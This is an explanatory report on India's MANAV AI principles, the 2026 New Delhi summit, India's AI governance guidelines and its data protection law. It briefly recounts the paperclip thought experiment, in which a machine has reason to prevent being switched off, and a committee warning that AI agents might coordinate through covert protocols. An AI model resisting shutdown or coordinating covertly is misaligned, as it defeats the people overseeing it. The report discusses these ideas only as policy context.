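# Modi's MANAV principles and his call for global AI standards at the 2026 New Delhi summit

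## What Modi said, and where he said it

Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, announced MANAV, a set of five principles for artificial intelligence (AI), at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The name is an acronym and also the Hindi word for "human". The summit was an intergovernmental meeting and exhibition that drew delegations from more than 100 countries. In the same week, Modi asked for worldwide AI standards comparable to those of aviation and shipping, and he invited companies to design and develop AI in India for the rest of the world.

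Modi set out this vision across several texts of different kinds. He introduced MANAV in a speech and made the comparison with aviation and shipping in an interview. He did not mention MANAV in the interview, or either industry in the speech.

| Date (2026) | Statement | Published form | Five principles | Shared standards | Invitation to build in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | ANI interview | English transcript | No | A global compact; aviation and shipping as the comparison | No |
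| 19 February | Inaugural address | Hindi-English transcript and English translation | Yes | Standards for marking AI-made content | Yes |
| 19 February | Remarks to the Leaders' Plenary | Official summary in reported speech | No | A trusted global data framework | No |
| 22 February | Signed article | English newspaper text | Yes | Standards for marking AI-made content | Yes |
| 22 February | Mann Ki Baat broadcast | Official English text | No | No | No |

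### The February statements

The Indian news agency ANI published its interview with Modi on 17 February, the second day of the summit. Lokmat Times carried the agency's dispatch from that day as *AI stands at a civilisational inflection point*. The transcript is on the Prime Minister's Office website, PMIndia, as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*. It has nine questions, on subjects from biased AI systems to the future of India's IT industry. The transcript's headline comes from the last answer, in which Modi said he wanted India to reach that rank by creating AI as well as using it.

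Modi discussed international standards in part of one answer, after ANI asked how the government was protecting Indians from misuse of AI. He said the world needs "a global compact on AI", a shared agreement on principles whose legal form he did not specify. He cited the "global norms in aviation and shipping" as a precedent for common AI standards.

Two days later he gave the inaugural address at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the secretary-general of the United Nations were in the audience, according to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the official summary. Modi compared AI with the first fire, with writing and with wireless signals. He spoke about jobs and about children's safety, and he argued for open code against countries and companies that prefer to develop AI in secret. MANAV occupies a few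 lines in the middle. In the full English text from PMIndia, each principle has one line of explanation:

- **Moral and Ethical Systems:** ethical guidelines should underlie AI.
- **Accountable Governance:** rules should be transparent and oversight robust.
- **National Sovereignty:** data belongs to those who generate it.
- **Accessible and Inclusive:** AI should be a "multiplier" and never a monopoly.
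- **Valid and Legitimate:** AI must be lawful and verifiable.

Modi said nothing more about the principles that morning. The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) issued a longer explainer of MANAV the same day, but officials wrote the added detail, so it is weaker evidence of what Modi meant.

Later in the address he called for "global standards" to deal with deepfakes, a narrower problem than the one he had in view in the interview. He wanted digital content to have authenticity labels that tell people whether it is real or made by AI. He closed with the invitation to industry: "Design and Develop in India. Deliver to the World. Deliver to Humanity."

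On the same day Modi spoke more briefly to the Leaders' Plenary, the session for heads of state and government, ministers and international bodies. PMIndia's official record, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is a summary in reported speech, so most of the wording comes from the Prime Minister's Office. At the plenary, he suggested that AI training should respect data sovereignty and draw on a trusted global data framework, that AI platforms should make their safety rules visible and checkable, as a "glass box", and that clear human values should guide AI. None of these suggestions contradicts MANAV, but the one about safety rules is more specific than anything in the five principles, because Modi addressed it to AI platforms and named what they should disclose.

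Newspapers abroad began running a signed article by the prime minister on 22 February. Malaysian readers got The Star's *Shaping a human-centric future for AI* (2026) that day, and the Manila Bulletin published Modi's *Shaping a human-centric future for AI* (2026) on 28 February. The full text is also on Modi's own website, in narendramodi.in's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), with a credit to The Jerusalem Post. Much of it condenses the inaugural address for foreign readers, with some changes. Modi now calls MANAV a "framework for human-centric AI governance", which sounds more official than a vision. He also addresses his call for standards to the "global community", urging it to create shared standards for verifying the sources of content and for watermarking, which means placing a signal in AI-made content that software can detect later. He added that Indian law already requires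 labels on such content.

The 131st episode of Mann Ki Baat, Modi's monthly radio programme for an Indian audience, also aired on 22 February. In the official English text, PMIndia's *PM's address in the 131st episode of Mann Ki Baat*, he called the summit a "turning point" in how the world will use AI but mentioned neither MANAV nor global standards.

### Which words are Modi's own

Modi gave the inaugural address in Hindi with a lot of English mixed in. The transcript in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026) keeps the mixture, which shows that the full English text from the Prime Minister's Office is a translation. DT Next's *AI-enabled sign language interpretation, live dubbing of PM's speech* (2026) reported that software dubbed the speech live into 11 languages, including English, so English-speaking listeners may have heard another version.

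Translation matters little for most of the vision, because Modi said the names of the principles almost entirely in English. He also used English for "global standards", "monopoly", "multiplier" and the whole of the closing slogan. The exception is the line on data under National Sovereignty, *jiska data, uska adhikar* (roughly "whose data, their right"), which he said in Hindi apart from the word "data". The official translation, the official summary of the speech and the signed article each word this line differently, so any argument about who holds the right should start from the Hindi.

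Rediff's *India should be among top three AI superpowers* (2026) described the interview as one with ANI's "text service", and Modi probably answered in writing. His sentences on the global compact repeat, almost word for word, the English version of a statement he made to the G20 group of large economies in November 2025, which the Embassy of India in Kathmandu published as *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit*. He would be unlikely to reproduce a translator's phrasing three months later if he were speaking without a script, so the passage is best read as settled government language. The Hindi original on PMIndia also uses the English words "global compact", so that term, at least, does not depend on the translator.

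### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where representatives of 29 governments and executives from a handful of AI companies discussed catastrophic risks from AI and ways to reduce them. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

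The summits' titles reflect a change in subject, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Paris organisers focused mainly on innovation and economic opportunity, and widened the discussion of risk to include jobs and the environment. Some people who work on AI safety thought this was a mistake. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

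India openly took the change further. Modi told ANI that his government had deliberately chosen the word "impact" to emphasize "meaningful and equitable outcomes, not just innovation". The Central Bureau of Communication's *India's AI Journey for Inclusive Growth* (2026), part of a government booklet on the February broadcast, says more bluntly that the summit "moved beyond the abstract fears of artificial intelligence". In his inaugural address, Modi divided people into those who see fear (*bhay* in Hindi) in AI and those who see fortune (*bhagya*), and said that India sees fortune.

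The summit's agenda shifted from safety to impact more than Modi's own remarks did, though safety stayed on the programme. "Safe and Trusted AI" was the theme of one of the summit's seven working groups; the others dealt with matters such as economic growth, access to AI resources, skills and science. At the Leaders' Plenary, Modi raised the paperclip problem, a well-known AI safety thought experiment in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it. Two of the principles he proposed for the compact, human oversight and safety-by-design, would have fitted easily into the discussions at Bletchley Park.

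### The motto and the Global South

The summit's motto was *Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya*, which the government translates as "welfare for all, happiness of all". Modi called it India's "benchmark" for AI. In the interview he used it to argue that because AI systems learn from knowledge and data that societies all over the world have produced, the benefits should reach all of those societies and early adopters should not hoard them.

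India often claims to speak for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. None of these countries had hosted a summit in the series before India did. Modi told ANI that India was creating a platform for "under-represented voices and development priorities", and he listed farming, public health and access in many languages as central issues for the meeting. At the Leaders' Plenary, he asked that the Global South's priorities be central to AI governance.

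He also offered these countries India's experience with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems on which both public and private services can run. India's best-known examples are the identity system Aadhaar and the payments system UPI. Modi said they succeeded because the government built them as a public good with an open design and planned from the start for a population of 1.4 billion, including people who cannot read. He proposed adding AI to such systems, for instance to direct welfare payments and detect fraud, and recommended the result as a "scalable model for the Global South".

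Hosting the summit also served India's own ambitions. A government that wants to be one of the world's three leading AI powers has different interests from a country that mainly hopes for affordable access to other people's models. Modi did not discuss that difference in any of the February texts. He seems to imply that products that work for India's large and varied population will work elsewhere, but that does not settle who controls them.

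### India's position before 2026

Modi told ANI that India had "consistently advocated a balanced path" on AI. As evidence, he cited the 2023 declaration of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and the discussions in Paris, both from before the New Delhi summit.

GPAI is a group of governments that runs joint AI projects and endorses the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It held its 2023 summit in New Delhi, shortly before India took over as lead chair. Modi opened it on 12 December with a more urgent speech than any he gave in 2026. In PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he said that countries already have "agreements and protocols" on other international issues and should likewise build a global framework for the ethical use of AI. He wanted it completed within a time limit and wanted it to include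 protocols for testing and deploying high-risk or frontier AI tools (frontier tools being the most capable of the time). He also asked the experts there whether a software watermark could show that a product was AI-generated, so the idea of marking content predates MANAV by more than two years.

The ministers approved their declaration the next day. All 29 members adopted it, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). This is a separate text from the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers backed India's plan to widen access to computing power, datasets and other resources for AI research. They made agriculture a new priority and promised to seek more members among low- and middle-income countries. They also committed to keep working on safety "within our respective jurisdictions". The declaration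 contains no testing protocols, no watermark and no deadline for a global framework. It supports Modi's claim that India has pressed for wider access to AI, but it is weak evidence of progress towards common rules.

In Paris, fourteen months later, Modi co-chaired the summit with Macron and gave the opening address. He called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" (PMIndia, 2025) and offered to host the next summit in India. Business Standard quoted him as saying that governance is not only about managing risk but "also about ensuring access to all, especially the Global South", where computing power and other capabilities are scarcest. India was one of 58 countries that signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text did not go far enough in defining global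 governance or addressing national security.

The phrase "global compact" came after Paris. Modi used it at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025. PMIndia's *PM's statement during the G20 Summit* also records his demand that AI systems that affect human life, security or public trust be "responsible and auditable", which is absent from the ANI interview. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* pointed out that he made the proposal despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any international oversight of AI. In Johannesburg he had not yet compared the compact with the rules for aviation and shipping.

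## Ethics, accountability and lawfulness: three of the five principles

In Johannesburg, Modi asked for AI that is "responsible and auditable". Three of the MANAV principles address the same concerns: Moral and Ethical Systems, Accountable Governance, and Valid and Legitimate. Modi gave each of them only one line, so the fullest official account is the government's explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026), which matches every principle with Indian laws and programmes. All those listed for these three principles existed before Modi spoke.

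### Moral and Ethical Systems

In PMIndia's English text of the address, Modi explains the first principle only by saying that AI "must be built on ethical guidelines". He did not say which guidelines he meant or who should write them. At a minimum, a developer would need written ethical rules and would have to test each system against them before release. A ministry that buys AI would have to put similar conditions in its contracts and reject systems that fail them.

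PIB made a stronger claim, writing that Modi had "emphasised fairness, transparency, and human oversight as non-negotiable principles". The official English text of the speech contains neither the word "non-negotiable" nor any reference to fairness. Modi did praise transparency while arguing for open code, and he touched on human oversight by comparing AI to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He had also talked about bias and human oversight in the ANI interview two days earlier. PIB's officials may have gathered these themes from several statements, but the speech does not support the claim that Modi set three fixed conditions for AI.

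PIB gave two examples of the principle in practice. Under the National Education Policy of 2020, schools teach computational thinking and the basics of AI. In a campaign for responsible AI, India also gathered 250,946 pledges within a single day, which Guinness recognised as a world record. According to PIB, the pledges turned ethical AI into "a collective national commitment".

The number shows that the organisers could reach a lot of people in a day, but even if every pledge came from a different Indian, only about one person in 5,600 took part. A count also cannot show whether the signatories went on to behave differently, which would require following up with them. The pledges and the school lessons are aimed at the public and may help people use AI more carefully, but they place no duty on the companies that build it.

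Modi said more about ethics at the Leaders' Plenary, where he brought up the paper clip problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips keeps turning the world's resources into them because nothing in that goal gives it a reason to stop. It bears its makers no ill will, but it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it would make fewer paper clips if they did.

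PMIndia's summary records Modi's conclusion that humans must always determine the direction of the technology. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The people in the story did determine the machine's direction, and their instruction was clear, but they failed because of what they left out of it. A developer today can write good ethical guidelines and still fail to make a system follow them in situations nobody foresaw. Much of AI safety research is about getting systems to act on guidelines, while Moral and Ethical Systems, as Modi explained it, deals with having them.

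### Accountable Governance

Modi asked for "transparent rules and robust oversight" under the second principle. With transparent rules, developers would know in advance what the state requires, and the public could see it too. Robust oversight needs someone outside the company who can investigate it and order changes. Most of the work would therefore fall to a ministry, which would have to publish the rules, choose an overseer and give the overseer enough power and staff.

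PIB placed the IndiaAI Mission "at the heart of" this principle and credited it with structured oversight of AI in the public sector. The Mission is mainly a funding programme. Its managers can set conditions for projects they fund, but this gives them no power over a company that takes none of the money.

The second instrument on PIB's list is more relevant. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the drafting committee, which the ministry had set up after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance by a panel of India's central bank:

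- Trust is the Foundation
- People First
- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
- Understandable by Design
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Officials have described this list in different ways. In an explainer of the Guidelines published on 15 February, four days before the speech, PIB emphasised "innovation over restraint", the sutra under which India should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. In the MANAV explainer, PIB described the same document as a framework "rooted in trust, equity, accountability, and fairness" and left that sutra out.

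The committee's central decision was to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology, and to rely mostly on existing laws and regulators. For example, the police can already use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the central bank can make rules for AI in banking. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", but it wanted the government to review existing laws and amend them where they fell short.

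One such gap concerns liability. Under the Information Technology Act, a platform that merely carries other people's content has legal immunity for it. The committee thought many AI systems would not qualify, because they generate or modify content themselves, and it asked the government to clarify the law. It favoured grading a company's responsibility by its role, the level of risk and the care it took.

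The Guidelines create no offence or fine, so a company that ignores them faces a penalty only if its conduct breaks some other law. The committee asked companies to obey Indian law, adopt voluntary codes, publish transparency reports on the risks of their systems and give people a way to complain. By its definition, voluntary measures "lack … legal enforceability or punitive action". It hoped that auditors, competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees would put pressure on companies instead. It also proposed rewards such as official certificates and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new technology with some legal protection.

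The committee used firmer language in a few places. It recommended that the government "mandate" complaint mechanisms and "impose obligations" on developers and deployers in proportion to the risk of harm. The government would need new rules or a new statute to act on that advice.

The committee also came closer to addressing the paper clip problem than Modi's one-line principles do. It warned that AI agents, which act with little human supervision, might coordinate through covert protocols. It recommended human approval at critical decision points and suggested automatic circuit breakers where systems act too fast for a person to intervene, as in high-speed share trading.

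MeitY carried out one of the committee's main proposals in 2026. It set up the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from the privacy association IAPP, called the group India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. An expert committee followed within days, and News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) described its role as advisory.

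The committee had suggested that the government's principal scientific adviser chair the new group. The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* reported that the chair is instead Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT. A minister has more political influence than an adviser, but Vaishnaw's ministry is also responsible for promoting AI, so the group is less independent of the industry than a separate regulator would be. The group's task is to develop and coordinate policy, which falls short of the robust oversight Modi described.

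### The "glass box"

Modi's most practical suggestion about accountability, made at the plenary, was that AI platforms adopt a "glass box" approach instead of a "black box" one. He argued that open safety rules would make companies accountable and encourage ethical business conduct.

Modi wanted companies to open up their safety rules, which might cover the tests a model must pass before release, the requests it should refuse and the steps staff take after an accident. The metaphor can be misleading because engineers usually call a model a black box when nobody can trace how it gets from an input to an output. The remedy for that problem is an explainable model, whose individual decisions people can follow, which is different from what Modi was asking for.

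Explaining how a system works and publishing its rules and test results are different kinds of openness, and a company can offer one without the other. An AI developer could publish every safety rule for a chatbot that its own engineers cannot fully explain. A bank could score loan applications with a simple points table that any clerk understands, but keep the table and its error rate secret. Rejected applicants mostly need an explanation of the decision, while a government worried about a powerful new model has more use for the safety rules and test results.

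The demanding part of the proposal is that the rules should be verifiable. Anyone can criticise a company's published rules or compare them with a rival's, but checking whether the company follows them requires testing the model, reading internal records or questioning staff. Modi did not say who would do this. The transparency reports that Ravindran and colleagues recommended would cover part of the glass box, since companies would publish test results or share sensitive ones with regulators in confidence, but the reports are voluntary. The committee dealt with explainable decisions separately, under Understandable by Design, and asked for them only as far as technically feasible.

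### Valid and Legitimate

Under the last principle, AI "must be lawful and verifiable". Lawfulness adds little for a developer, who has to obey Indian law anyway, but it is a useful reminder for a ministry to find a legal basis before using AI to make decisions about citizens. Verifiability is more ambitious, because a developer would have to keep records of how it built and tested a system and let somebody independent check its claims.

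Engineers use "valid" differently, to describe a system that does the job it was built for. Modi's explanation doesn't mention accuracy, so a system could meet the principle as he worded it, with perfect paperwork, and still be wrong much of the time.

PIB also widened this principle. Its explainer puts "Trust, Safety, and Legality" under V, adds transparency and connects the principle to deepfakes, which Modi had discussed in a separate part of the speech. The main instrument is the 2026 amendment to India's rules for online platforms, which regulates AI-made content. It is the only item on PIB's lists for these three principles that binds companies. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, noted in March that platforms that fail in their legal duties can face prosecution under existing laws. But the amendment deals with only one kind of harm and does not cover a biased hiring tool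 or an unreliable medical model.

PIB also cited the Safe and Trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission, which funds work on reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and assessing risk. It wrote that such safeguards "translate ethical intent into enforceable standards". That is an overstatement, because an auditing tool does not oblige any company to accept an audit.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to the same part of the Mission. The government announced it in January 2025 in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) as a hub that universities, research institutes and companies could join to take on projects. Modi told ANI that it gave India "a dedicated mechanism" for responsible AI. In the Guidelines, the committee asked the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and companies, train officials and represent India in the international network of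 such institutes. None of these tasks gives it the power to demand a model from its developer, delay a release or issue a fine. The committee left enforcement to each sector's regulators.

Opinions differed in late 2026 on how substantial the institute was. New India Samachar had counted eight responsible AI projects in March. In October, twenty months after the government's announcement, Hindustan Times' opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) described such institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. The headline implies that the writer thought India did not yet have such a body, though an opinion piece is weak evidence about the institute's actual work. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, said that India's immediate priority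 should be the ability to test AI systems independently, ahead of any further set of principles.

### Towards an AI law

When Modi presented MANAV, his government held that India needed no general AI law. It had said so to the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

That position changed within five months of the summit. On 3 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI but "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Later that month he said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, had begun to regulate access to some frontier models. He warned that an Indian framework would "take some time" (IANS,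 2026, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*).

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its main subject. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he went further, saying the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He did not say what duties the law might impose.

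The ministry missed the deadline. *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the delay on 6 December. New models are a poor reason to wait, because developers will keep releasing them. Ten months after Modi called for transparent rules and robust oversight, India had a minister who favoured an AI law, but it did not yet have a bill or a consultation paper on what a bill should contain.

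### A welfare office looks for fraud

Modi's proposed uses of AI in government include directing welfare payments and detecting fraud. Both are good tests of the three principles, because mistakes in either can leave poor people without income.

Fraud-detection software can sound accurate and still flag mostly honest people. An imaginary state welfare office pays pensions to one million people, 1% of whom are cheating. It buys software that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest pensioners. The software will flag 9,000 cheats and 19,800 honest people. If the office automatically stops payments to everyone flagged, more than two thirds of the people it harms will have done nothing wrong.

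| Principle | What the office and its supplier should do | Who checks at present |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and Ethical Systems | Test whether the software flags some groups wrongly more often than others; have an officer review each case before payments stop | The office itself; the Safety Institute could help but cannot insist |
| Accountable Governance | The supplier publishes its test results; the office publishes its error rates, the rules for using a score and the name of the official in charge | No AI regulator; the state legislature and public auditors, as with other spending |
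| Valid and Legitimate | Find legal authority for stopping a payment; keep a record of each score, the reasons for it and the officer's decision | The courts, if somebody brings a case |

The tests in the first row would have to suit conditions in India. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that testers should look at language, regional accent, gender, caste, religion and income. For instance, software that learned from old fraud cases might treat a misspelt name as suspicious, which would disadvantage people whose names clerks often transcribe from another script.

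A pensioner who loses her payments has some remedies, mostly under laws that are not about AI. The Right to Information Act of 2005 requires public bodies to give the people affected by administrative decisions the reasons for them. She can also use it to ask for records, although the office may try to withhold the supplier's trade secrets. She can ask the state's High Court to review the decision. Ravindran and colleagues recommended a complaint channel that works in several languages and answers in a reasonable time. It would be quicker and cheaper than a court, but the Guidelines don't require the office to set one up.

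This partly supports the government's view that existing law can handle many of the risks. But the pensioner has to act first, and she may not know that software had any part in the decision. No Indian AI law requires the office to tell her, or to measure the error rate before it starts using the software, when that information would be most useful.

### Are the principles too general to break?

Critics of high-level AI principles often object that nobody can break them. This objection easily applies to Moral and Ethical Systems, since almost any company can write "ethical guidelines" and no court could find one in breach of a demand for them. Accountable Governance applies mainly to the government, and Modi set neither a standard for robust oversight nor a date for achieving it. The lawfulness half of Valid and Legitimate can be broken, but only because other laws already impose the duties.

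Several groups have called for firmer AI governance. *Bharat for AI Enabling Frameworks for Trust* (2026), from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, noted criticism that India's mix of acts, advisories and guiding principles is piecemeal and leaves companies unsure of their duties. It proposed that a multi-party parliamentary committee develop a coherent framework. In June, the software industry body Nasscom and the UN human rights office called for principles to be put into practice. IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reported that participants at their meeting discussed audits, impact assessments and complaint procedures. Padmanabhuni wants a regulator "with actual teeth" that can investigate incidents and delay the release of unsafe systems.

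The usual reply is that a government should start with principles, watch what goes wrong, and then write rules that fit, because if it legislates too early it may regulate the wrong things. Ravindran and colleagues made this argument for voluntary measures, which they expected to supply evidence for binding rules later. Mangalwedhe adds that India mostly uses models from other countries, so a blanket law could burden start-ups without affecting the companies that train the models. He would keep regulation voluntary for models but make it binding for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services, including the welfare office.

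The reply defends the Guidelines well but MANAV less well. The committee said that voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matures, and that each sector's regulators would then enforce them. Modi gave no such path. His principles also came after the Guidelines and the amended platform rules, and served as a new heading for both. They could still matter if the promised law turns them into duties, for example by requiring public offices to publish error rates or by giving the Safety Institute access to models. Until then, the objection largely holds.

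The ideas behind the three principles predate MANAV. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, and India already supports them through GPAI. They cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Under them, developers should keep data and decisions traceable and help people challenge harmful results. In 2021, UNESCO's member states, including India, adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI. Under it, AI should be subject to human oversight, audits and ethical impact assessments, and should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Both texts are non-binding, like MANAV, but are more specific about what developers and governments should do.

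Modi's contribution here is mostly presentation. He condensed a long list into a few lines under a Hindi word that his audience at home would remember, and he made lawfulness and verification a separate principle. He departed further from the two older texts by including National Sovereignty, which neither organisation treats as a principle of its own.

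## Data sovereignty and wide access: the other two principles

The government has explained National Sovereignty in three ways. In PMIndia's English text of the inaugural address, the principle means that "Data belongs to those who generate it". In the signed article on narendramodi.in, Modi asked for "respect for national rights over data". In its explainer, PIB extended sovereignty to "data, algorithms, and digital infrastructure" and listed domestic computing power, Indian models and chip-making as ways to secure it. PIB attributed this wider meaning to Modi, but in the address he did not describe algorithms or infrastructure as matters of sovereignty.

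Each wording favours a different holder. People generate data when they speak, shop or fall ill, but a company can also claim to generate the records it pays to collect. A national right belongs to the state. The Hindi line, "whose data, their right", doesn't settle the matter, because someone must first decide whose data it is. Five days after the speech, Modi drew attention to an article in which his minister Hardeep Singh Puri listed "sovereignty over data" among India's organising ideas for AI, according to IANS's *PM Modi highlights success of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That phrase doesn't specify the holder either.

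### A farmer's voice recordings

Suppose a rice farmer in Odisha phones an advice service and asks in Odia why her crop is turning yellow. The Indian company behind the service records calls from her and 100,000 other farmers. It then sells the recordings to an American developer, which uses them to train a speech model.

If the data belongs to the farmer because she did the talking, she can refuse the sale or ask for a share of the price. If it belongs to the company because it made the recordings, the company can sell them without asking her. If the right is national, a ministry could block a sale that she and the company both want, or allow it over her objection. Under PIB's version, the ministry may also want an Indian developer to train the model on computers in India, and that would satisfy PIB's aims even if nobody had asked the farmer.

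The example resembles services that Modi praises in the signed article, such as Sarlaben, an AI assistant from the dairy cooperative Amul that advises 3.6 million dairy farmers in their own language, and Bharat VISTAAR, a multilingual platform with weather and market information. Such services could build up large and valuable collections of farmers' questions.

### What Indian law gives each holder

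The main law is India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. It gives individuals certain rights over data about them and places duties on whoever decides how to use it, but it doesn't make anyone the owner of data. It covers only personal data, meaning data about an identifiable individual. The farmer's recordings would count if the company stored them with her phone number, and perhaps even without it if her voice could identify her. Soil readings that reveal nothing about a person fall outside the Act, so it gives neither the farmer nor the company any right over them.

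The company could use the farmer's question to answer her, because she provided it voluntarily for that purpose. Selling the recording for AI training is a different purpose and would normally need her consent. The request must be in plain language, and she must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages in the constitution's Eighth Schedule, which include Odia. Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that also asks for a patient's contact list. Even if the patient agrees to both requests, her consent does not cover the contacts.

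She can withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. The company must then stop using her recordings within a reasonable time and erase them, unless another law requires it to keep them. She can also ask which other companies received them. But withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, and the Act has no rule on retraining a model. A developer that had already finished training could delete her recordings and argue that it may keep the model.

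The Act may be hard to apply to the American developer, because it covers processing outside India only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. It would probably cover a developer that sells its speech model to Indian farmers, but it would not cover one that sells the model only in the United States. The Indian company would still have needed consent before handing over the recordings.

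Several exceptions matter for AI training. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so if the farmer had posted her question as a video, the Act would let a developer use it without her consent. The Act also exempts research and statistics, provided nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require researchers to use no more data than necessary and keep it secure. Neither text defines research, so a company might try to present training a commercial model as research.

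The government can also excuse start-ups from giving notice, erasing data and answering requests about it. Most of the Act's duties do not apply when an Indian outsourcing firm handles data about people abroad under a foreign contract, except basic responsibility for the data and its security. The principle of "Whose data, their right" therefore offers little to a Kenyan whose medical records are being labelled by a Bengaluru firm for a foreign AI developer.

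The state has the strongest position. It can reuse data from one welfare scheme to decide whether someone qualifies for another. Its agencies do not have to erase personal data when a citizen asks. The central government can exempt an agency from the whole Act on grounds such as national security or public order. Under the Rules, it can also demand information from companies and forbid them to tell the person concerned where disclosure might harm security or sovereignty.

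| Holder | Official wording in its favour | Powers over the farmer's recordings under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer | Data belongs to those who generate it | Refuse or withdraw consent; ask who has the recordings; have a company erase them |
| The advice company | The same, if recording counts as generating | Use or sell them for purposes she has agreed to; no ownership |
| The state | National rights over data | Restrict transfers abroad; demand information; exempt its own agencies |

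Under the law, a company can be fined up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to keep data reasonably secure and up to 500 million for most other violations, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). The fines go to the government, so the farmer would gain nothing from them directly.

### Rights on paper until 2027

The farmer could not have used any of these rights in 2026. PIB had announced the "full operationalisation" of the Act in November 2025, but the government was bringing it into force in three stages. The provisions setting up a regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect at once. Registration for consent managers followed in November 2026. The provisions on consent, access, erasure and penalties take effect only in May 2027. The exact day is uncertain. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026)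 gives 13 May, but the Delhi Government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives 14 May.

A consent manager is a company that lets people give, review and withdraw all their consents in one place but cannot read their data. This could help a farmer who has agreed to a dozen notices over the years and forgotten most of them. Applicants must be Indian companies worth at least 20 million rupees, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), and the ministry opened a website for applications in November. They apply to the Data Protection Board, which had no members yet. MeitY advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, but a ministry official said on 14 November that the appointments were still not final, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

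Lawyers had noticed the problem well before then. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, wrote in August that the board existed only in law, although courts were already referring people to it. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked in late November whether the board would be ready for the consent managers. The government still has until May, when the main duties begin, to fill the seats. Even a full board may find it awkward to deal with ministries, because the central government appoints the members for two-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them.

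The Act's amendment to the Right to Information Act took effect immediately, 18 months before the individual rights that were supposed to balance it. The amendment gives officials more room to withhold personal information. The digital rights group SFLC.in argued that it bars disclosure even when disclosure would be in the public interest. PIB disagreed, pointing out that another clause still lets officials release information when the public interest outweighs the harm. PIB is right that the clause survives, but anyone who wants such records now depends on an official to apply it.

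### Sending data abroad

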